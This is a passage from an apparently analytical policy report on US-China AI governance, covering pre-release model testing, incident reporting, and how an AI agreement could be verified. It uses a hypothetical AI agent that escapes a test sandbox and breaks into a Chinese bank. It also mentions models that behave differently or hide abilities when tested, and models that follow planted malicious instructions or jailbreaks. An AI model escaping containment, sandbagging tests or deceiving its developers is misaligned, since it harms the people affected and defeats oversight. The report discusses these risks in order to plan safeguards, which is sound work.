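MacCarthy's two proposals are hard to reconcile. In the Brookings proposal, MacCarthy warns that Beijing would see pressure on open models as a covert way to hold China back, yet the certification plan would keep uncertified Chinese models off American platforms. Starting with an exchange of information, as MacCarthy suggests, would help only a little. Washington would also have to test American open-weight models, which its current framework reportedly leaves out, because a test that only Chinese models had to pass would look like a trade barrier.

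### Common terms for risks and tests

Two governments that test models before release must answer many of the same questions, such as which abilities are dangerous and how long testers should spend looking for them. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the official dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The leaders had not mentioned a shared tool in their September statements, so Bessent's remark is some evidence that pre-release review has given officials a subject to discuss.

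Similar rules haven't given the two countries a common measure. Chinese officials judge the content of a model's answers, while American officials measure its hacking ability against a secret threshold. If they exchanged results, neither would learn which of the other's models could break into a bank.

Camp and Bachman expected the two countries' different priorities and values to make common ground harder to find (*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2025). Narrow technical subjects avoid some of this difficulty. For example, testers can agree on whether a model has escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, without agreeing on what the model may say about politics.

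At the October discussion at Brookings that China Daily covered, Sheehan suggested that experts compare ways of building sandboxes that actually contain a model, and ways of testing models that behave differently once they recognise a test. China's filing standard covers neither problem. American and Chinese experts could still work on them together, whether or not their countries' rules are alike, because both countries face them.

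### Officials with the same job

MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks partly on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. Both governments now have staff who review models, so they should find it easier to send people who can understand each other.

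But the American and Chinese reviewers examine different things. The Americans who know most about the hacking test also work for the NSA, which spies on China, so neither government is likely to let the two sides share their findings freely. CAISI would be a more natural partner for China, but it has lost influence in the United States.

Governments also don't have to send their model reviewers to talks. Tariff negotiators led the AI talks in New York in September, even though both countries already had model reviewers. MacCarthy and Schonander want talks to include technical experts alongside officials senior enough to speak for their governments. Camp and Bachman suggest including experts from America's national laboratories, at least in unofficial talks. Their report comes from one of those laboratories, Sandia, which has an interest in the suggestion, but Chinese experts may find it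 easier to meet laboratory scientists than NSA staff.

### Does regulation weaken the case for racing?

*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument in AI safety discussions. It holds that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't do so unless China slows down too, and China won't.

Evidence that China regulates AI might cast doubt on the claim that it won't slow down. An American who learns that Chinese companies need approval to launch a chatbot has less reason to believe that Beijing will let them release whatever they want. Chinese officials could draw a similar conclusion about Washington from its treatment of Anthropic's Fable.

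So far, this hasn't persuaded American leaders. In September 2026, after China had spent years building the world's most detailed AI regulations, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Qi (2026) reported that Bessent also stressed the importance of staying ahead, in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the state-run Global Times.

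They could know about China's rules and still hold their position. Those rules don't stop a lab from training its next model as fast as its chips allow and using it internally. Someone who fears losing a race to build the most powerful AI has little reason to be reassured by a content test at the end.

People may also keep making the argument because it is useful to them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and argues that the idea of a race now crowds out meaningful policy. If companies benefit from that idea, better information about Chinese law won't be enough to end it.

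Chinese reactions to American calls for a slowdown were mixed. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development while tightening chip controls on China and cracking down on Chinese distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering".

In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that the official attacks were mostly about how Amodei described China. Much of the wider technical and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but didn't reject it. Some doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan was feasible. Some influential policy experts told Sheehan and Zhuang they were interested in slowing development as one response to growing risks.

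Private conversations can't show how common that interest is. They suggest that real American restraint could persuade some people in Beijing, provided it didn't coincide with new measures against China. For now, similar rules can plausibly correct the belief that the other country takes no precautions, but they do much less to reduce the fear that it will build a more powerful model first.

### Learning from the other country's rules

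Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from how China makes its rules work, including how it writes standards with outside experts and revises them often. China could learn from American research on dangerous AI abilities, a newer field in China. Sheehan adds that the next advance in testing could just as well come from Chinese researchers, who have had to be inventive with less computing power.

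American officials can already read published Chinese standards without Beijing's help, though Chinese officials can't see classified American tests. Talks are more useful for sharing what the documents leave out, such as which test questions proved worthless or how companies train models to pass. Some of these lessons still won't transfer, because a method that works when Chinese regulators can block a launch may fail when an American developer can decline the test.

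### An AI agent breaks into a bank

Each country could usefully borrow from the other on incident reporting. Take again the case of an American company's AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Suppose it copies the records of 12 million customers. The bank notices at 9:00 Beijing time on Monday 1 March 2027, and the American developer finds out at noon.

The CAC issued China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents in September 2025, and they took effect that November. Operators of critical infrastructure, probably including this bank, have one hour to report a serious incident to the police and their sector's authority. A leak affecting more than 10 million people counts as "major", so the sector's authority has another half hour to tell the national regulators. Most other companies would have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator.

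The American reports would come much later, under state laws:

| Latest time, in Beijing | Who reports | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 10:00 | The bank | The authority for its sector and the police |
| Monday 1 March, 10:30 | The authority for its sector | The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security |
| Thursday 4 March, noon | The developer, if New York's law applies | New York state |
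| Tuesday 16 March, noon | The developer, if California's law applies | California's emergency services office |

Officials in Beijing could therefore know about the attack three days before the developer had to tell any American official. The federal government might find out even later, because California's office may forward reports to Washington but doesn't have to.

California might not receive a report of a data theft that hurt nobody. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

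If both reports did reach the national governments, each government would have information the other lacked. The Chinese report has to describe the affected systems, the damage, the likely cause and any clues about the attacker. The American developer would know which model had escaped, what it had been asked to do and whether it was still running.

China could send the time of the attack and the internet addresses it came from. The United States could reply with what the developer knew, including any other Chinese systems the agent had reached, so that Chinese officials could warn the organisations that run them. Neither government would need to reveal customer records, the flaw in the bank's software or the agent's method of attack.

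Kyle Chan of Brookings calls this kind of approach "selective sharing". At the October event, Chan suggested that the two governments start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public, rather than settling detailed disclosure rules first. By mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would receive a warning or what would happen next (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Experts saw promise in agreed procedures for such warnings but considered mistrust an obstacle (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

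In this case the two sets of rules help because they differ. China's rules require the victim to report, while the American rules require the developer to. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American bank instead, the Chinese developer might have no duty to report it, because the CAC's measures are written for organisations whose own networks suffer harm. The Chinese government might then first hear of the attack from the American government.

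Each government could close the gap in its rules by copying part of the other's system. American lawmakers could shorten their reporting deadlines from days to hours and require a report to the federal government. Chinese regulators could make developers report serious incidents that their models cause outside China.

### What aviation needed besides similar rules

American and Chinese aviation regulators have tried to build cooperation on similar rules. The two countries signed a general agreement on aviation safety in 2005, but the detailed procedures for approving each other's aircraft did not take effect until October 2017, according to China Daily.

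US and Chinese aviation rules were an unusually good match. China gives many of its aviation regulations the same part numbers as the American ones. For example, Part 25 covers large airliners in both countries. In the *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its Chinese counterpart declared their systems "sufficiently equivalent or compatible" and based the arrangement on "mutual confidence and trust" in each other's technical competence.

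They spent years trying to establish that confidence. In an exercise called shadow certification, the FAA watched Chinese officials assess the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet, to judge whether the Chinese regulator could assess the aircraft properly, according to FlightGlobal. The exercise began in 2010 and ended in early 2015, after disputes between the two regulators. The FAA (2018) describes the process behind the 2017 procedures as a multi-year joint review of the certification system.

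Under the procedures, the regulators also maintain confidence by naming contacts, telling each other about important changes to their systems and checking samples of approvals. Staff who disagree about an aircraft can refer the dispute to more senior officials. The regulators accept some minor design changes automatically but examine new or risky designs in detail.

Even then, the FAA was unwilling to rely on China's approval of a whole airliner. Six weeks after the procedures took effect, the FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) listed subjects on which the agency wanted more evidence of Chinese competence. For large airliners, the list included every rule on flight performance and handling, and most of the rules on design, engines and equipment. The FAA could shorten the list as it gained experience with Chinese aircraft.

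The Chinese regulator had encouraged manufacturers to seek FAA approval for the ARJ21 and the larger C919. Fortune (2024) reported that the ARJ21, in commercial use since 2016, still had no FAA certification in March 2024. The C919 remained largely confined to China in October 2025, according to Aviation Today's *Global Avionics Round-Up from Aircraft Value News (AVN)* (2025). These reports don't establish how much technical, commercial or political problems contributed to either outcome.

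The arrangement seems to have been more useful to American exporters than to Chinese ones. According to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Aviation Certification* (2024), American companies submitted almost 4,000 applications for foreign approval from 2019 to 2021, and 75 percent of them went to five markets, including China. Over the same period, more than 90 percent of the foreign products that the FAA reviewed came from the European Union, Canada and Brazil.

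Regulators can also lose some confidence in each other after an accident. Industry representatives told the GAO that foreign regulators had begun asking American manufacturers for more data, partly because they trusted the FAA less after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

AI regulators are much further than aviation regulators from recognising each other's approvals. They have no matching rules like those in aviation, and American officials can't explain changes to a framework they keep secret. In an AI version of shadow certification, CAISI staff might watch Chinese regulators review a model, but that review would be a test of the model's answers. MacCarthy's certification plan would therefore need years of preparation, even if both governments wanted it.

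The aviation procedures for reporting defects are a better model for the next few years. Each regulator must tell the other about known dangerous faults in aircraft it has certified, immediately in an emergency. The FAA can warn China's regulator about a fault in a Boeing jet and still insist on examining Chinese airliners itself.

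## Could filings, tests and labels be used to verify an agreement?

Filings, tests and labels could supply some of the records needed to verify an agreement, but on their own they would prove very little. A company files with its own government, which is one of the parties whose compliance is in doubt. Researchers have proposed much stronger methods, such as counting chips and fitting monitoring devices in data centres, but few would yet work against a state determined to cheat.

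Checks matter because neither government wants to be the only one holding back. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

### What verification needs

A government that wants to check another country's promise needs a declaration from that country, a way to test whether the declaration is true, and a way to find anything left out of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this into four questions: whether the country did what it declared, whether that complied with the rules, whether it is using its declared data centres for anything else, and whether it has data centres it hasn't declared.

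A country that wants to cheat only has to evade one of these questions, and it will choose the easiest. Even perfect inspections of every declared data centre are therefore worth little if the country can hide another one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the example of Iraq in the late 1980s, where the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to judge each country on a much wider range of information.

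Verification also depends on what a country promises. A country can show that it tested a particular model by producing the evidence, but it can't produce similar evidence that no other model exists.

### A sample pledge

Suppose both governments promise that no developer in their country will release a model above a set level of hacking ability until someone has tested it. Each existing tool would tell the other government something:

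| Tool | What the other government could learn | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registry | That a company uses a certain algorithm | Anything about hacking ability |
| Model filing | That a company submitted a service before launch | Whether anyone tested its hacking ability |
| US review | At most, that a developer says it took part | The test, the threshold and the result |
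| Labels | Which company's service made a file and, in California, which version of the system | Whether anyone tested that system |

China's model filing is the most useful of these because the CAC publishes a list. An American official could compare the list with the chatbots that Chinese companies offer online and ask about any missing from it. But the filing process doesn't test a model's hacking ability, and the American test for that is classified.

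Labels might occasionally expose an undeclared release. But a model that attacks computers mostly produces code and commands, which would carry no Californian label and probably no Chinese one.

Open-weight models are the easiest to check. American testers can download a Chinese one and measure its hacking ability, which would show whether it was above the threshold, though not whether anyone had tested it first. Chinese testers can only send questions to a closed American model. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them different answers. Washington could therefore check this pledge more easily than Beijing could, at least while China's best models are open and America's are closed.

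The pledge also covers only the release of models. A lab could train a model that is very good at hacking and use it internally, or give it to an intelligence agency, without breaking the pledge. The governments could extend the pledge to internal use, but neither China's filing rules nor the American order reliably covers models that a developer never plans to release. Officials would then have to look for unannounced models, and a register of announced ones wouldn't help them do that.

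The government itself could also cheat. If Beijing quietly exempted a favoured lab, its own agency, the CAC, would be keeping the records, and the NSA would be keeping them if Washington did the same. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight sets of enforcement proposals, acknowledges that it doesn't cover how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

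### How much a filing should change an official's mind

The numbers in this example are invented. An American official initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is keeping the pledge. If China is honest, the expected filing appears only 95 percent of the time, because paperwork sometimes gets lost. If China is cheating, the filing still appears 90 percent of the time, because a company with something to hide has good reason to file normally.

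In a hypothetical group of 100 honest parties and 100 dishonest ones, an official sees filings from 95 of the honest parties and 90 of the dishonest ones. About 51 percent of the filings (95 of 185) come from honest parties, so a filing barely raises the official's confidence that a party is honest above the initial 50 percent. If inspectors visit instead, and honest parties pass 95 percent of the time while cheats pass half the time, 95 of the 145 parties that pass are honest. Passing an inspection therefore raises the official's confidence to about 66 percent.

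| What the official sees | How often if China is honest | How often if China is cheating | Belief that China is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filing appears | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| The filing doesn't appear | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| China passes an inspection | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| China fails an inspection | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| China passes four independent inspections | 81% | 6% | 93% |

Evidence is more useful the more differently honest and dishonest parties behave. A long filing can be as uninformative as a short one if either kind of party would submit it. An official would learn more from a missing filing than from one that arrived on time.

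Repeated inspections can build a lot of confidence, but they also raise the chance of a false alarm. With these numbers, an honest China would fail at least one of four inspections almost a fifth of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous results in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving to closer investigation or temporary shutdowns before any penalty. The inspections also have to be independent, because if a cheat can use the same trick each time, later inspections add almost nothing to the first.

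The same arithmetic shows why hidden sites matter. Suppose inspectors would catch nine in ten cheats at declared data centres but only two in ten at secret ones. If cheats had to use declared sites, a clean result would raise the official's confidence that the other side is complying to about 90 percent. But a sensible cheat would use a secret site, so a clean result leaves that confidence at only about 54 percent.

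### Counting chips

Most serious proposals begin with chips because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones, whereas a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify many of the remaining owners but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

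Avellar and Grunewald assess ten ways to check on exported chips, all of which the United States could introduce in about a year. They rate document checks as weak, because companies can forge documents, and on-site inspections as highly effective. Smugglers may still try to deceive inspectors. In a 2026 smuggling case involving people connected with the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors alleged that the smugglers had set up non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers in place of machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection.

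Inspectors could also require an owner to deliver a randomly chosen chip within 24 to 48 hours, perhaps to the nearest American embassy. An owner who had smuggled the chip elsewhere would struggle to get it back in time.

Another method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a server at a known location. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing a version. Someone could still cheat by using very fast private connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else, or by hacking the timing servers.

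All of these checks serve American export controls, so they don't give China a way to check on the United States. An agreement would also have to cover chips made by Huawei and chips that never leave the United States. China would presumably want its own inspectors in American data centres, and no American export rule provides for that.

### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest part of any agreement based on chips. A data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses roughly 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. A data centre with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of cooling found on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

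Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The test was very small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a country could disguise a larger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How easily a country could hide a violation depends on what the agreement forbids. By early 2025, developers were already using close to hundreds of thousands of chips to train frontier models, and a country would struggle to hide a site that large. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a secret data centre too small to train the world's best hacking model might still be large enough to run it.

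### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are being used for, without stealing the model. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, because they could tell missile types apart by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent physical measurement that experts everywhere would accept as evidence of danger.

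Researchers are testing how well electricity use can show whether AI chips are doing the work their operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw, including cases in which someone hid training inside work declared as answering users. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter can't confirm by itself that the declared work took place, and that the operator controls almost everything else about the machine, including its speed and idle time.

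Another approach is to record the data going in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. Each device would calculate a hash of the data passing through it. A hash is a short string that is always the same for the same data but doesn't reveal the data. An auditor could later pick a moment, ask the operator for the original data and have it checked against the hash. A separate secure facility would examine the data, so the auditor would never see it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

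Some verification hardware is already in trials. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, an engineering firm that develops this equipment, describes a pilot system that repeats a data centre's declared calculations to see whether the results match. The startup Lucid Computing is running another trial on servers with H100 chips, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Because Amodo has an interest in the field's success, the results of the Lucid trial will be better evidence than Amodo's own description.

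Some Nvidia chips also have a built-in security feature, "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed test on a model without either seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that states could hack current versions, and a new design would take years to spread. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust Nvidia's design and the United States Huawei's. Separate devices beside the chips avoid part of this problem, because manufacturers can make them with older technology that both sides can inspect.

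### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can do some verification without new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that most other methods need years of research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes a domestic precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

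International precedents are less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. The possibility of an inspection may still deter cheating, but negotiators shouldn't assume that governments will demand one just because a treaty allows it.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are close to ready. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It is much harder to say how well this would work, because a secret project needs only a small, loyal staff, and a Chinese engineer who reported one to a foreign inspector would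 be taking a great personal risk.

### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness | What domestic filings could add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Could start now, with access | Lists of companies, services and data centres |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Close to ready, but nobody knows how effective | Names of the people who signed a safety report |
| Chip counts and location checks | Inspections exist; remote checks about a year away | Export licences and ownership records |
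| Satellites | Work for large sites | Building and power permits to compare with images |
| Devices beside the chips | Early pilots | Declarations of what each data centre runs |
| Security features in chips | Available, but probably not secure against states | Fingerprints of the models that companies filed |

Harack and colleagues judge that governments couldn't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology, but it also assumes the political will to pay for the work and install the equipment. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by Chinese and Western researchers, is more cautious about timing. It says practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and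 involvement from officials and companies.

### A filing that would help

Domestic filing could become more useful if it included evidence that is hard to fake. For the sample pledge, a developer might file a hash of its finished model, which its government would pass to the other country. Testers from both countries would then run an agreed hacking test in a data centre that both had inspected, and only the result would leave the building. After launch, inspectors would choose servers at random and check that the model running on them had the same hash.

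The last step matters because a developer could otherwise submit a harmless model for testing and release a different one. Amodo says its tools could eventually prove that the model in use is one that passed certain tests. If such a filing appeared in 95 percent of honest cases but a cheat could produce one only 20 percent of the time (again, invented numbers), it would raise the official's belief from 50 to about 83 percent.

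The two governments are a long way from being able to verify an agreement this way. Every update to a model changes its hash, so a developer that updated its model weekly would need a new filing each week. Washington would have to share a hacking test, and Beijing would have to start requiring one. The model might also hide its abilities during the test. Matching hashes would prove only that the developer released the model it had tested, and a dangerous model could still pass a poor test.

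### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The United States has persuaded China to open sensitive records to foreign inspectors before. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For years, Chinese authorities denied it full access to the firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audited such companies.

Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, as the National Law Review reports. Under the act, companies could be removed from American exchanges if the PCAOB couldn't inspect their auditors. The act threatened about 200 China-based companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US, China Agree on Protocol for American Accounting Regulators*, and about $1.5 trillion in securities, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on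 Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations*.

On 26 August 2022, China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) calls it the most detailed and prescriptive agreement the board had reached with China. In its announcement, the PCAOB said it could now inspect any firm it chose and see all the audit papers it needed, "with no loopholes and no exceptions". It added that the real test would be what happened in practice.

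Inspections followed that autumn. According to a statement carried by the legal publisher CCH, Chinese authorities had kept to the agreement, "at least in 2022". The board's staff had been free to choose which audits to inspect and to question the people involved.

Auditors already kept detailed papers, but these became useful evidence for Washington only when the board could choose any file and open it. China's filing process for AI models also produces papers, and an agreement could let American inspectors choose any filed service and ask to see them. At present, the inspectors would learn little from these papers about a model's hacking ability.

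The audit agreement is a weaker precedent for letting inspectors examine the models themselves. Leaked audit papers could embarrass a company or reveal business secrets, while a leaked hacking model could arm the other country. China also opened its audit firms to American inspectors without getting the right to inspect American auditors. It got continued access to American investors instead. An AI agreement would have to give Beijing access to American companies, and possibly to tests that the NSA runs.

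Washington would also need a threat as strong as delisting. The closest equivalent is probably cutting off access to American chips or cloud platforms. But Beijing itself blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 for months, so a threat to withhold chips might be less effective than the threat to delist those 200 companies was.

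## How could similar rules deepen suspicion?

Similar rules could deepen suspicion if each government believes that the other uses safety tests for espionage, trade or censorship. But the United States and China were rivals long before either tested an AI model, and much of their distrust would exist whatever their rules looked like.

### Early access to dangerous abilities

A government that tests a model's hacking ability before release learns what the model can do before almost anyone else outside the company. It can use that head start to fix software flaws or to help its spies break into foreign networks.

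In the commentaries by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, Jen Roberts, who works on cyber policy at the Atlantic Council, argues that the American review order of June 2026 should soon hurt ransomware gangs, which depend on victims who are slow to install fixes. Roberts expects it to trouble China and other states less, since they can go on using open models. Over time, though, Roberts thinks testing frontier models before their public release would give the US government "a significant intelligence advantage" and shape how it plans both cyberattacks and defences. This is one analyst's forecast, but a Chinese official could easily reach the same conclusion, because the NSA both helps run the tests and spies on China.

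China has had a comparable arrangement for ordinary software flaws since 1 September 2021. Its regulations on security vulnerabilities in network products say a company must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

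Suppose a Chinese company discovers on a Monday that attackers can take over its routers, and needs three weeks to write a fix. The company must tell the ministry by Wednesday. Until the fix is ready, Chinese officials know a way into every one of those routers that most of their owners don't know about.

The ministry takes the duty seriously. In late 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after the company reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its maintainers but didn't promptly tell the ministry. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the new rule had led Chinese state hackers to use a larger number of previously unknown flaws. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, as it couldn't see which flaws had passed through the ministry.

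Beijing can reply that early reports help it protect Chinese networks, and that American agencies also keep some of the flaws they find. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or save it for spying. American companies have no general duty to report new flaws to the government first, but officials will presumably see many flaws through the clearinghouse that the June order created before the fixes reach users.

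The similarity between the two systems probably adds little to this fear. Americans were already worried about the Chinese rule when the United States had no comparable review of AI models. The NSA was also reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks by early June, before the review framework existed, so it evidently didn't need the framework to get a powerful model. Pre-release review mainly makes such access more regular, because the NSA can expect to see each new model from every participating company.

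Chinese reactions to Mythos suggest that the model itself was enough to cause alarm. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026), Chinese officials asked for access to it and didn't get it. Some Chinese security contractors admitted that they had no comparable tool to retaliate with, and the founder of one of them, 360, wrote about the need to lead in both attack and defence. Anthropic had restricted Mythos for safety reasons, and some in China responded by wanting a similar model of their own.

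Each government could show that its testing is at least partly defensive by reporting flaws to the other country's companies. Will LaRivee, another of the Atlantic Council commentators, considers coordinated channels for disclosing flaws more plausible than a sweeping safety agreement. If American testers found a flaw in a Huawei router and told Huawei, Beijing might believe the testing was partly defensive, because the Americans would be giving up a way to spy on the router's users.

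### Rules that a rival can't read

Washington has good reasons to keep its hacking test secret, since a published test could help attackers or let developers train for it. But the secrecy also forces Beijing to guess what happened during testing. Suppose the NSA examines a model and the company launches it a month later. The model may have scored below the threshold, or the testers may have used it to find software flaws and then either sent out fixes or kept a few flaws for themselves. Beijing would see the same launch in every case, and a cautious Chinese planner would prepare for the possibility that the testers had kept some flaws.

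Americans outside the security agencies have much the same problem. Steven Tiell, also writing for the Atlantic Council, points out that Congress, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure will have to act on assessments "they cannot independently verify". Chinese officials have even less chance of checking the NSA's findings than an American hospital does.

The choice of agencies also affects what a rival infers. *Trump's New AI Order Raises the Stakes in China-US Tech Competition* (2026), published in The Diplomat the day after Trump signed the order, described it as bringing the "national security state" closer to AI companies. It predicted a more divided global AI order, with growing scrutiny of Chinese models' security, data and politics. American officials face a similar difficulty with the CAC, which is also a party organ. They can read its test standard, but they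 can't see what its officials ask of a company in private.

A defender of the American design would say that the tests would be worse without the NSA, which knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, but Washington could still publish rules on what the agency may do with the flaws it finds, and those rules wouldn't reveal any test questions.

The United States chose secrecy, which similar rules did not require. China publishes the pass marks for its mandatory tests, and if Washington followed its example, Beijing would have less to guess about. The NSA has such a large role because of the rivalry between the two countries, but so little is public because of how the order is designed.

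### Testing the other country's models

In his 2025 AI Action Plan, Trump told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found the Chinese models weaker and much less secure. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

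The evaluation results would be useful to a company choosing a model, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also helps sell American AI abroad, so a Chinese reader could reasonably take the evaluation for advertising.

CAISI has since published several more evaluations, including one of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025), one of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), and a joint study with Britain's AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

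| Published | Chinese model | Compared with leading American models | Another finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind on hacking and software tasks | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English |
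| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind | Cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 tests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against step 28.5 | Finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts |

The later evaluations are harder to dismiss as advertising. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was good value, and it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. But V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, and only one about eight months old on CAISI's tests. Some of CAISI's tests aren't public, which makes them harder for developers to train for but also impossible for DeepSeek to check.

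In the Kimi K3 study, the Chinese model never took full control of the target on a benchmark of 41 software flaws, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of them on average. In the South China Morning Post article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) wrote that the result challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. Still, someone determined to be suspicious can object to any score for a Chinese model, because a low score can be read as promoting American models and a high one as making China look dangerous.

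The comparison also measured the models' ability rather than how much help an ordinary user could get from them. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An amateur hacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than its score suggests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports that Britain's testers have separately found that open models are catching up with closed ones in hacking.

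Some members of Congress doubt that tests can show whether Chinese models can be trusted. In a report on these models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. The report also found that Chinese models can behave differently from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is technically plausible, since a hidden behaviour might appear only in rare circumstances. A Chinese developer could therefore pass every test and remain under suspicion, and Beijing could make the same argument about American models.

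The Huawei warning predates both countries' AI rules, so Washington didn't need similar rules to distrust Chinese technology. A government testing centre does make that distrust more specific and backs it with numbers. The numbers can also reduce alarm, as those in the Kimi K3 study did, and Beijing would probably find CAISI more credible if it published equally detailed reports on the weaknesses of American models.

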